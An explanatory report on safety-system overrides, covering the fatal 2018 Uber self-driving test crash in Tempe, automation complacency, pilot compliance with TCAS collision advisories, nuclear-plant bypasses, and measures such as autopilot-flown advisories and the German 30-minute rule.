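| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver brakes 0.7 seconds later. |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to avoid her, but the software failed to predict her path. It normally predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle to travel along its lane, and an unknown object to stay where it was. None of these predictions put Herzberg in front of the car until she was almost there.

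Herzberg's previous positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, but the software discarded them and treated her as a new object whenever its classification of her changed. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks, but its software did not properly allow for them. Its training for backup drivers included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones.

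### One second without braking

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration of gravity) or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. For one second, the software held back its planned braking while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The driver could take over during this time.

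If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, even though hard braking could still have made the collision less severe.

Uber was worried about false alarms. Soon after the crash, it told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", the broadcaster KQED reported. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause an accident. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of these another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of the 25 followed sudden braking. It accepted that briefly suppressing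 braking might be technically reasonable, but objected to combining this with a design that would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

The software's alarm also gave the driver very little help. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says the software alerted the driver when the suppression began, but the NTSB found that the alarm sounded only when the suppression ended. A driver already watching Herzberg would have braked before then, and any other driver had 0.2 seconds to respond.

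Removing the suppression alone would not have been enough. A rough calculation from the car's recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to a little over 30, because the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach the permitted maximum. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

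### Whether Volvo's system would have saved Herzberg

Volvo's simulation assumed that the driver did nothing. City Safety detected the danger from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided a collision in 17 of the 20 variations because the braking delayed it long enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The outcomes differ so much mainly because City Safety would have braked hard at once, while Uber's software waited and then ruled out hard braking.

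Volvo's assumption of ideal sensors is a serious weakness because it left out a problem that was part of Uber's reason for switching City Safety off, which was that the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. The simulation shows what a standard Volvo might have done, but not what would have happened if Uber had left City Safety on and changed nothing else. The fairer comparison is with a test car on which Uber had already fixed the interference, as it later did.

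The car was also travelling at or just above City Safety's 43 mph limit for pedestrians, at between 43 and 45 mph for most of the last six seconds. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce a car's speed by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian. From about 43 mph, that would leave an impact speed of around 15 mph, but the simulated collisions were all below 10 mph, and the NTSB does not explain the difference. Even at 15 mph, the impact would have been much less violent than the actual one at 39 mph.

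Independent tests support Volvo's general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing the road when the car was travelling at up to 37 mph. David Zuby, the research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, told Claims Journal (2018) that Herzberg might not have died if the system had been able to intervene.

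Automatic braking has performed less well in ordinary traffic than in the simulation. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. These figures include some crashes that no brakes could have prevented, so they don't estimate the chance that automatic braking would have worked in Tempe. They do show that darkness can defeat such systems, but this is a weaker objection in Tempe than on an unlit road, because five of the six streetlights near the crash site were working.

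City Safety would probably have prevented Herzberg's death if Uber had made it work alongside its own system. There is weaker evidence that leaving it switched on would have been enough.

### What the driver was doing

A camera facing the driver recorded the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. At 45 mph a car covers a third of a mile in that time. In the three minutes before the crash, the driver looked down 23 times.

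The driver told investigators that she had put her personal phone away in a purse, and that just before the crash she was attending to the tablet Uber had installed for reporting problems. But the tablet's records showed no use for the previous 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

An attentive driver would very likely have seen Herzberg. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found the road much brighter than it looks in the car's video, which shows her only about two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The driving officer knew where to look, so 637 feet is a generous estimate of how far away a driver could have noticed her. Allowing for the curve before the crash site, the NTSB estimated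 that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

This estimate is probably conservative. It includes the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but the car would have stopped within about 70 feet, which it covered in just over a second at full speed. Even so, a driver who looked up one second before impact had no time to recognise the danger and brake.

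### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The NTSB attributed the driver's long distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. It cited research that found such complacency in simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People tend to be less complacent when the monitoring task is simple, and they are worse at detecting failures that are rare. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

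Improving the automation can therefore make the system more dangerous overall. Suppose a car makes 100 serious mistakes a year and an alert driver misses 1% of them, leaving one uncorrected. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to ten, but the driver, who now has almost nothing to do, misses 20%. The number of uncorrected mistakes doubles to two a year. With other numbers the improvement would be worthwhile, but its benefit always depends on how much attention the driver loses.

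Operators also come to underestimate a risk when nothing goes wrong. The driver in Tempe had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Each uneventful trip made looking away seem safer. The same thing may have happened to the train driver at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn, if he had previously released automatic stops quickly without consequences.

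Whether a failure triggers an alarm also matters. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's system gave an alarm that it was disengaging, and the driver took control three seconds later. So this driver could respond to an alarm while distracted, but did not notice a problem that had no alarm. The three-second delay suggests that an alarm at the start of the suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late.

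Complacency can lead to deliberate rule-breaking as well as lapses of attention, because people are more willing to break a rule when doing so seems safe. It may therefore help explain why the driver streamed a television show despite knowing that Uber prohibited phone use, a breach that prosecutors later followed with criminal charges. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an overview of its work on automated vehicles, lists both unintentional mind-wandering and intentional misuse as results of complacency.

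Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 other drivers who had violated its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber usually checked the recordings only after somebody reported a problem, so the real number may have been higher. It later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' task would be, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

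### How the driver became the last protection

Uber weakened several protections, each for its own reason:

| Protection | What Uber did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and braking | Switched them off in self-driving mode | Radar interference and competing brake commands |
| Hard braking by Uber's software | Delayed it, and ruled it out if it could not prevent the collision | False alarms |
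| A second person in the car | Removed them in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to record problems, and Uber could run more cars |
| A camera facing the driver | Seldom checked the recordings | None given |

Until autumn 2017, the driver watched the road while a second person, in the passenger seat, recorded anything unusual. The second person could also have spotted a hazard, and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television. When Uber gave both jobs to the driver, it lost these safeguards and gave the driver a new reason to look away from the road.

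Each of the first three decisions made Uber more dependent on an attentive driver, yet Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were attentive. Any one of these decisions might have been tolerable if the other protections had remained. For example, Volvo's automatic braking might have compensated for a distracted driver, and a second person in the car might have made up for the loss of that braking.

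Nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing these risks together. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that the self-driving division had a technical team for system safety, but no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also carried out a safety manager's duties.

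The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross the road there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. It found that Uber had switched off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities", which removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

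Board chairman Robert Sumwalt emphasized the role of Uber's management more than the Board did in its formal statement of probable cause. At the meeting on the crash, he called the failures of the driving system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem" at the company, according to FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its public-road tests the day after the crash. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's system drove.

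Uber also rewrote the parts of its software that had failed. The new version kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when it could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. Uber reported that the changes had not led to more false emergency braking. That is encouraging only for speeds of up to 25 mph, because at 45 mph a car has to assess objects much further away, so false alarms might be more common.

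Uber tested a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which would have prevented the collision. Like Volvo, Uber was assessing its own product, and its engineers already knew what the software had to recognise. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of its technical changes before the crash.

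Uber put a second person back in each car and limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager. The NTSB thought these measures began to address the problem, and asked Uber to finish its formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. Another developer has since bought the self-driving division.

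## How often overrides help and how often they harm

Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, presumably with Volvo's emergency braking switched off on most of those trips. Only the trip in which a car killed Elaine Herzberg led to a federal investigation, so a study of overrides based on accident reports would include that trip and leave out the others.

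### Why a list of disasters cannot give a rate

Accident reports alone don't show how often operators are right to override a safety system. Suppose that operators override 1,000 automatic stops in a year. In 900 cases the system is wrong and the override is sensible. In the other 100 the system is right, but only one of those overrides leads to a death. Investigators publish one report, about the fatal override. They would publish the same report if all 1,000 overrides had been mistakes and only that one had caused harm.

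Larger collections have the same problem if their cases were selected for seriousness. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory reviewed human performance in 37 events at US nuclear plants, all from a programme for identifying precursors of severe accidents. Such a sample can show how people contribute to dangerous events, but not how often they make the same mistakes without consequences or prevent an event.

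To calculate how often overrides help or harm, researchers need a denominator, such as the number of times the system acted. To weigh the help against the harm, they also need to know how often the system was right when people overrode it and when they obeyed it.

### When an override pays

Let p be the probability that the system is right, given everything the operator can see. Let H be the harm of overriding the system when it is right, and G the harm of obeying it when it is wrong. For simplicity, assume that the other two cases cause no harm.

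An operator who overrides risks harm H with probability p, so the expected harm is pH. An operator who obeys risks harm G with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p)G. Overriding therefore pays when

(1 − p)G > pH

which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + H).

The table applies this to two invented cases. Only the ratio of H to G matters, so G is 1 in both. The probability for the drug alert comes from the earlier example in which 95 of 1,085 alerts were real.

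| | Rarely wrong collision warning | Noisy drug alert |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is right (p) | 95% | 8.8% |
| Harm of overriding a right system (H) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Harm of obeying a wrong system (G) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm of overriding (pH) | 950 | 0.44 |
| Expected harm of obeying ((1 − p)G) | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Overriding pays if p is below | 0.1% | 17% |

The pilot should obey and the doctor should override because of how much harm each mistake would do, as well as how often each system is right. Even if only 5% of collision warnings were right, overriding would have an expected harm of 50, against 0.95 for obeying. A pilot would have to be more than 99.9% sure that a warning was wrong to justify overriding it. The doctor should also obey if overriding a correct alert would do more than about ten times as much harm as obeying a false one. It may therefore be right to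 obey an alert about a possibly fatal overdose even if such alerts are false as often as alerts about mild interactions.

G is not always small. For the crew at Staines, obeying a false stick push could have been fatal.

The operator can often change p by finding out more, as the driver at Ebenhausen-Schäftlarn could have done by making a phone call. When a system has made the situation safe for the moment, checking is usually better than obeying blindly or overriding.

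The rule also can't correct a misreading of the evidence. The crew at Three Mile Island would have estimated a low p and a high G from what they believed about the emergency cooling, so following the rule would have led them to take the same actions.

### How pilots respond to collision advisories

Resolution advisories provide some of the best data outside hospitals. Suitable radar stations can read each advisory from the aircraft's transponder, even where controllers do not see it. The radar track then shows whether the aircraft climbed or descended.

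The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports 1,725 advisories in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. When advised to climb, only 13% of pilots reacted within five seconds and reached 1,500 feet a minute, as the system's computer assumes they will. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too late, and 24% moved the opposite way.

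In a much larger study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They used two methods to measure what aircraft were doing eight seconds after an advisory. The strict method compares the aircraft's rate of climb or descent with the required rate. The lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react, then checks whether the aircraft has since changed its rate as fast as could be expected.

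| Advisories | Followed | Too weak or late | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, climb only | 13% | 63% | Not separate | 24% | Not separate |
| Europe, climb only, strict | 22% | 58% | Not separate | 18% | 3% |
| Europe, climb only, lenient | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Europe, all types assessed, strict | 38% | 24% | Not separate | 34% | 5% |
| Europe, all types assessed, lenient | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

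The strict method overstates how often pilots disobey advisories. An aircraft in level flight needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. With a five-second reaction time, the total is 8.1 seconds, so even a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed just misses the eight-second mark. A descending aircraft that receives an advisory to climb takes even longer, and the strict method may count it as moving opposite to the advisory when the pilot is already pulling up.

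This matters most for advisories to level off, which made up 65% of the total. The computer typically issues one when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is flying at the next level, 1,000 feet away. If the pilot levels off late, the strict method records an opposite response. The share of opposite responses fell from 34% after eight seconds to 17% after 12 and 11% after 16, among the advisories that lasted that long.

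Even by the lenient method, pilots properly followed only about a third of advisories to climb or descend. Pilots in level flight were the least responsive. Of 22 who received an advisory to climb, 15 did not respond within eight seconds. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. There were few of these, but the improved reversal software depends on them.

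These studies recorded how aircraft moved but not why, so their data don't distinguish pilots who misunderstood an advisory from those who saw the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger. The data also don't show how often the advisory was needed. Around Boston, controllers often let pilots keep themselves apart from other traffic by sight, including on parallel approaches to the airport, and TCAS has no information about these arrangements. This probably helps explain why advisories were so common there, compared with only about one every 7,000 flight hours in the European study.

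Some aviation organisations have wanted fewer unnecessary advisories (Olszta and Olson, 2011, *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*). Reducing them would raise p and give pilots less practice in ignoring the system.

### Why pilots did not follow them

In a voluntary survey covering the five years to 2017, Eurocontrol asked pilots why they had not followed resolution advisories, the collision-avoidance instructions issued by the cockpit system TCAS. It received 3,800 replies from 90 countries. *TCAS RA Survey* estimates that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 35%.

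This is close to the lenient radar result, in which pilots did not respond or moved the opposite way in about 10% of cases. The agreement is encouraging but partly coincidental, because the survey also covered advisories that pilots followed incorrectly, and pilots may not have noticed or admitted a weak response. The studies also cover different situations. About 46% of the unfollowed advisories in the survey occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with fewer than 3% of the advisories assessed by altitude in the radar study.

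The most common reason, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight. Eurocontrol did not accept this as valid. It considered that up to 38% of the decisions might have been legitimate:

- In 14%, following the advisory could have been unsafe because of nearby ground, a more urgent warning or the limits of the aircraft's performance.
- In 24%, the advisory was too short to act on, was false or incorrect, or came from traffic on a closely spaced runway.

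Pilots did not follow 11% of all advisories. Based on these shares, they may have had a good reason for about 4% of all advisories, and had none that Eurocontrol accepted for about 7%. They gave a safety reason for not following only about 1.5% of advisories. That is the closest these data come to a count of useful overrides, but it relies on pilots' own accounts, and nobody checked what would have happened if they had followed the advisories.

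Seeing the other aircraft is a stronger reason to override an advisory than Eurocontrol's verdict suggests, but the pilot has to be extremely sure, because pilots can look at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path. The other crew also has to respond to the override. In November 2011 a Finnair crew kept another airliner in sight and continued descending against an advisory to climb. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, but then received a reversed advisory and had to climb.

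The older conflict between advisories and controllers has also continued since Überlingen. In June 2011, over Switzerland, the crew of a Hahn Air business jet followed a controller's clearance to descend while they had an advisory to climb. The jet passed an airliner with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Both pilots were experienced managers, and their company's procedures required them to follow the advisory.

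Pilots can also bypass TCAS by selecting a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found this mode in use on 696 flights (0.6%), after excluding low altitudes and periods under five minutes. They thought most crews had selected it by mistake, but some readings may have come from faulty equipment. Another 1,715 flights (1.4%) had no TCAS protection because the system was switched off, out of service or missing. Airlines may legally fly for several days with a broken system, so these flights did not necessarily involve misconduct.

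### The effect on collision risk

Researchers measure the benefit of TCAS with a risk ratio. They simulate many encounters and divide the near-collision probability with TCAS by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that TCAS removed 90% of the risk. A near collision here means two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

A small amount of disobedience can remove much of this benefit. Suppose the ratio is 0.1 when pilots comply and 1 when they do nothing. If 10% of pilots do nothing, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so the remaining risk nearly doubles. If those pilots instead move the opposite way and double their original risk, the ratio becomes 0.29. These numbers are only an illustration, but Eurocontrol reports that its safety studies also found that poor responses would seriously reduce the benefit of TCAS. One crew's response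 can compensate for the other's failure, but only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters in the European radar study.

After the Überlingen collision, researchers found ten cases, including that one, in which a crew had moved against an advisory, the computer had failed to reverse the advisory, and the aircraft had collided or nearly collided. Kuchar and Drumm report that Eurocontrol used the flight hours examined to estimate that this happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision about once every four years. The estimate is based on only ten cases and applied to the software before version 7.1 made reversals easier.

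Recorded distances between aircraft weakly support the simulations. In the close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, aircraft whose pilots followed an advisory to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The average was 295 feet when pilots responded too weakly and 60 feet when they did the opposite. But the 407-foot average comes from only four cases and the 60-foot average from two. Among aircraft told to stop climbing, those whose pilots apparently disobeyed had the larger separation, 872 feet against 615 for those whose pilots complied. Most of the pilots who apparently disobeyed had probably levelled off late at their assigned altitude, where they would have been safe anyway.

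Another Eurocontrol review covered 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. A crew had not followed an advisory in two of the seven events in the most serious class. This suggests that disobedience matters in the worst encounters, but the review included only serious events, so it can't be used to estimate how often disobedience leads to one.

Flight recorders could settle some of the disagreement between the two radar methods, because they measure an aircraft's movements directly, while radar captures them only every few seconds. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has begun to use such data. Its *SIRM Insights* describes an analysis of TCAS events from April 2022 to March 2024, though low participation by airlines limited the analysis. IATA also planned to add measures based on the lenient method to its data service for participating airlines in 2025.

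### Why terrain warnings need a separate count

None of these percentages measure how often pilots comply with terrain warnings. A collision advisory often concerns an aircraft that the pilot can see and that may turn away, whereas terrain doesn't move and may be hidden by cloud. Obeying a false terrain warning usually leads only to an unnecessary climb, so the rule favours obedience even more strongly than it does for many collision advisories.

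The crashes at Mount Salak and in Papua can't show how often overriding a terrain warning helps or harms, because crashes exclude the crews that climbed away from a mountain and those that ignored a false warning and landed normally. To measure this, researchers would need to collect all terrain warnings from airlines' flight recorders, establish where the ground was, and measure how quickly each crew responded. They would also need to include flights on which somebody had switched the warnings off, since the recorders would show no warnings for the time the system was disabled.

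### Fourteen bypasses at nuclear plants

After the Chernobyl accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to learn how often operators violated procedures and with what consequences. NRC's *Task CH1* describes a plan, published in 1989, to search incident reports for violations connected with reactor scrams. The agency believed that violations were infrequent and seldom deliberate, but admitted that their extent and consequences were "basically unknown".

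In 1995, NRC staff identified 14 events in the previous 41 months in which operators had inappropriately bypassed or defeated engineered safety features, the systems that protect a reactor in an accident. *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, by Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, cites the count as evidence that operators were still making the kind of mistake made at Three Mile Island, despite the reforms that followed it.

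Fourteen events in 41 months is about one every three months, so such overrides had not died out, but the count doesn't include how often the safety features acted. Fourteen inappropriate overrides would be alarming if the features had acted 20 times in that period, but a small fraction if they had acted 2,000 times. The count also excludes appropriate bypasses, so it can't show whether overrides did more harm than good. In 2011 the NRC said its programme for generic safety issues would not pursue the 1989 plan further because it classed the work as a licensing matter.

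An average rate of helpful or harmful overrides might not be very useful. Bley and colleagues' method of estimating human error starts from the circumstances in which a crew is likely to go wrong. Trainers said they could make operators fail in a simulator by combining particular plant conditions with a particular expectation.

Suppose that one safety activation in 1,000 happens in misleading conditions, and that crews wrongly override the system in half of those cases and in one in 100,000 of the others. The overall rate of wrong overrides would be only about one in 2,000, but 98% of them would happen in misleading conditions. A crew facing such conditions, for example a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure, would have a 50% chance of making the mistake, about 1,000 times the overall rate.

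### Counting the times people prevented an accident

People can rescue a situation by overriding a system that is wrong. A comparison of good and bad overrides should exclude rescues in which no system had responded, such as the one by the operator at the French cosmetics plant.

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the pilots' union ALPA, a NASA research team argues that airline pilots spend most of their time taking actions that keep flights safe, and cites the US airlines' safety record as evidence. The general point is sound, since accident studies miss the hazards that pilots dealt with early. But most of these actions, like avoiding bad weather, don't override an automated system. The safety record also reflects better aircraft, better air traffic control and the safety systems themselves, so it can't show how much the pilots contributed.

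It is hard to identify overrides that prevented an accident. When an operator overrides a system and nothing bad happens, the system may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the operator lucky. The operator will naturally prefer the first explanation. Finding out which is true takes the same work as investigating an accident, and few organisations do that work when nobody has been hurt. Hospitals are the main exception, because reviewers can compare a sample of overrides with patients' records.

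Accident statistics can also miss the harm done by forbidding an override. On an icy day in 1996, a Washington metro driver asked to turn off the automatic speed control and was refused. The train slid into Shady Grove station too fast and hit a stationary train. A count of overrides would not include this accident, although an override might have prevented it. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) describes it alongside crashes in which drivers missed or cancelled correct warnings.

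Neither that collection nor the Munich S-Bahn's figures on red signals show how often drivers override protection systems. For chemical plants, cable cars and roller coasters, the evidence here consists of accidents and general reviews of accidents, which don't give a rate of overrides either. Records of self-driving tests give distances, trips and crashes, but when a bypass is always on, there are no separate overrides to count. The known disasters in these sectors don't show whether a typical override helps or harms.

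## Making an override slower, harder or impossible

When pilots ignore collision advisories, they often have no reason that Eurocontrol accepts, so one remedy is to make the advisories harder to ignore. Designers in several industries have tried to make overrides harder, with measures that range from asking the operator for a reason to letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Stronger measures prevent more harmful overrides, but they also do more harm when the safety system is wrong.

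The earlier rule for a single override extends to this choice, with p still the probability that the system is right, H the harm of a mistaken override and G the harm of mistaken obedience. Let b be the share of correct activations that operators override, and g the share of wrong ones. Removing the override then pays when

pbH > (1 − p)gG

For the collision warning in the earlier example, p was 95% and H was 1,000 times G. Removing the override does more good than harm if pilots override more than about one correct warning in 19,000, even if they would also have overridden every wrong one. For the noisy drug alert, p was 8.8%. If doctors override half of the correct alerts and 95% of the wrong ones, removing the override does more good than harm only if H is at least 20 times G.

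### Reasons, second people and delays

The mildest measure is to ask the user for a reason. This makes the user pause and leaves a record, but the user can choose any reason that lets them proceed. In the Boston primary-care system, clinicians who promised to monitor the patient did so in only about a third of the sampled cases. Asking for a reason also does little to stop a user who is sincerely mistaken. The dispatcher at Bad Aibling, for example, could have written "faulty signal" in the belief that it was true.

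A second person can stop somebody from acting on impulse, as with the two keys that Soviet plants introduced after Chernobyl. But the second person can be misled by the same information as the first. At Davis-Besse, one gauge misled five licensed operators.

An enforced delay can work even if nobody understands the situation correctly, as long as it is safe to wait. This suits a stopped train, and German investigators have proposed such a delay after automatic stops. It suits a running pump less well, because the pump may eventually cause damage itself. After Three Mile Island, US regulators and manufacturers soon decided that the rule that emergency injection had to run for at least 20 minutes was unnecessary.

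### What the German 30-minute rule requires

A stronger measure gives the automatic system priority over the operator. The German version is in KTA's *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), a rule from the country's nuclear safety standards committee. It has three relevant requirements:

- The plant's design must ensure that operators do not have to start any necessary protective action by hand in the first 30 minutes of an accident, with exceptions for very rare events.
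- Designers should let operators interrupt or reset a protective action by hand only in justified exceptional cases.
- Signals from the reactor protection system take priority over ordinary control signals, except for some signals that protect individual machines from damage.

The 30-minute requirement limits how soon the plant may depend on its operators, but it does not lock them out. The other two requirements restrict what operators can do and have no time limit.

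At Three Mile Island, an operator cut back the injection less than five minutes after the accident began. Under the German rule, the designers would have had to justify giving the crew that control, and the crew would have had less reason to think the plant needed their help so soon. But half an hour might not have been enough for them to find the fault. The crew at Davis-Besse found their stuck valve in about 20 minutes, while the one at Three Mile Island stayed open for more than two hours.

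Giving the automatic system priority also helps only if its logic is right. It would not have helped at the Westinghouse plants whose injection might never have started in a leak like the one at Three Mile Island. To guard against such errors, KTA asks designers to detect each accident through different kinds of measurement. It also warns against making intervention so hard that authorised staff can't do necessary work. The case for the rule rests more on this reasoning than on measured results.

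### Advisories flown by the autopilot

After Überlingen, ICAO told pilots to follow their collision-avoidance computer. Airbus (2023) describes the further step of connecting that computer to the autopilot. If an advisory comes while the autopilot is on, the autopilot flies the climb or descent. Pilots can also fly the manoeuvre themselves, using guidance on their displays. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, lists the option to fly by hand among its requirements for such systems.

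With this connection, a startled pilot who freezes still follows the advisory, which would not happen on an ordinary aircraft.

Researchers in the European programme for modernising air traffic management simulated what would happen if other manufacturers adopted the idea. Their report, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, assumed that 20% of pilots flying by hand ignore their advisories. The table gives the resulting risk ratios, where lower is safer.

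| How aircraft respond | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| All pilots fly by hand, and 20% ignore advisories | 0.323 |
| All aircraft have the automatic response, but the same pilots still ignore advisories | 0.309 |
| Half of the aircraft have it, and their pilots always let it act | 0.220 |
| All aircraft have it, and pilots always let it act | 0.125 |
| As above, but the autopilot takes seven seconds to start instead of four | 0.229 |

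About 93% of the improvement from 0.323 to 0.125 comes from protecting aircraft whose pilots would have ignored the advisory. Little other gain is possible in the simulation, because it assumes that pilots who respond by hand do so perfectly. The benefit therefore depends on what the non-responders would do with the new equipment. Those who froze or hesitated would probably leave the autopilot on, but those who ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft may well disconnect it.

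Slow automation can be worse than no automation. If the autopilot took seven seconds to start and 20% of pilots still ignored advisories, the risk ratio would rise to 0.386. The researchers recommended that the autopilot start within four seconds.

A quick response also lets the computer wait longer before it issues an advisory. The researchers tested advisories that came three seconds later, with an autopilot that reacted in two seconds instead of the usual five. Fewer aircraft received advisories, partly because some that were about to level off 1,000 feet apart no longer triggered one. Automating the response could therefore reduce nuisance alarms.

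Radar data do not yet show the benefit. Michalski and Drozdowski found no significant differences in compliance between aircraft types over Europe, but this is a weak test because many Airbus aircraft did not have the function. Only 31% of the A320 family and 33% of A330s operated with it in September 2021, according to the aviation-safety article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

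### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Aircraft computers can also limit what the pilot commands even when there is no emergency. Insurance Journal reports that Airbus models built since the late 1980s will not carry out dives or turns that the computer classes as unsafe. Boeing has traditionally left more authority with the pilot, though its newer designs also have some computerised limits. On the 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls or pushes hard enough can go past it.

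A limit that yields to force lets the pilot exceed it in an emergency the designers did not foresee. This design relies on pilots pulling very hard only when they have a good reason. But pilots may also pull hard because they are confused, as the captain of the Colgan flight did when he pulled with 160 pounds of force against a stick pusher that was correctly lowering the nose. With working Airbus protections, pulling the control fully back would have held the wing just short of a stall.

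But the Airbus limits need reliable data. In 2009, an Air France A330 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic, and its flight protections disconnected. The pilots then lost control, and all 228 people aboard died. It is sensible to switch off a limit when its data fail, but this leaves the crew without protection when they are already confused. A 2013 FAA report found that in more than 60% of 26 accidents, pilots had made errors after automation shut down abruptly or behaved unexpectedly. The sample included only accidents, so the figure does not measure how often crews coped with such events.

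### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Fighter pilots can become disoriented or fixated on a target, and tight manoeuvres can make them lose consciousness, so that they cannot respond to a spoken warning.

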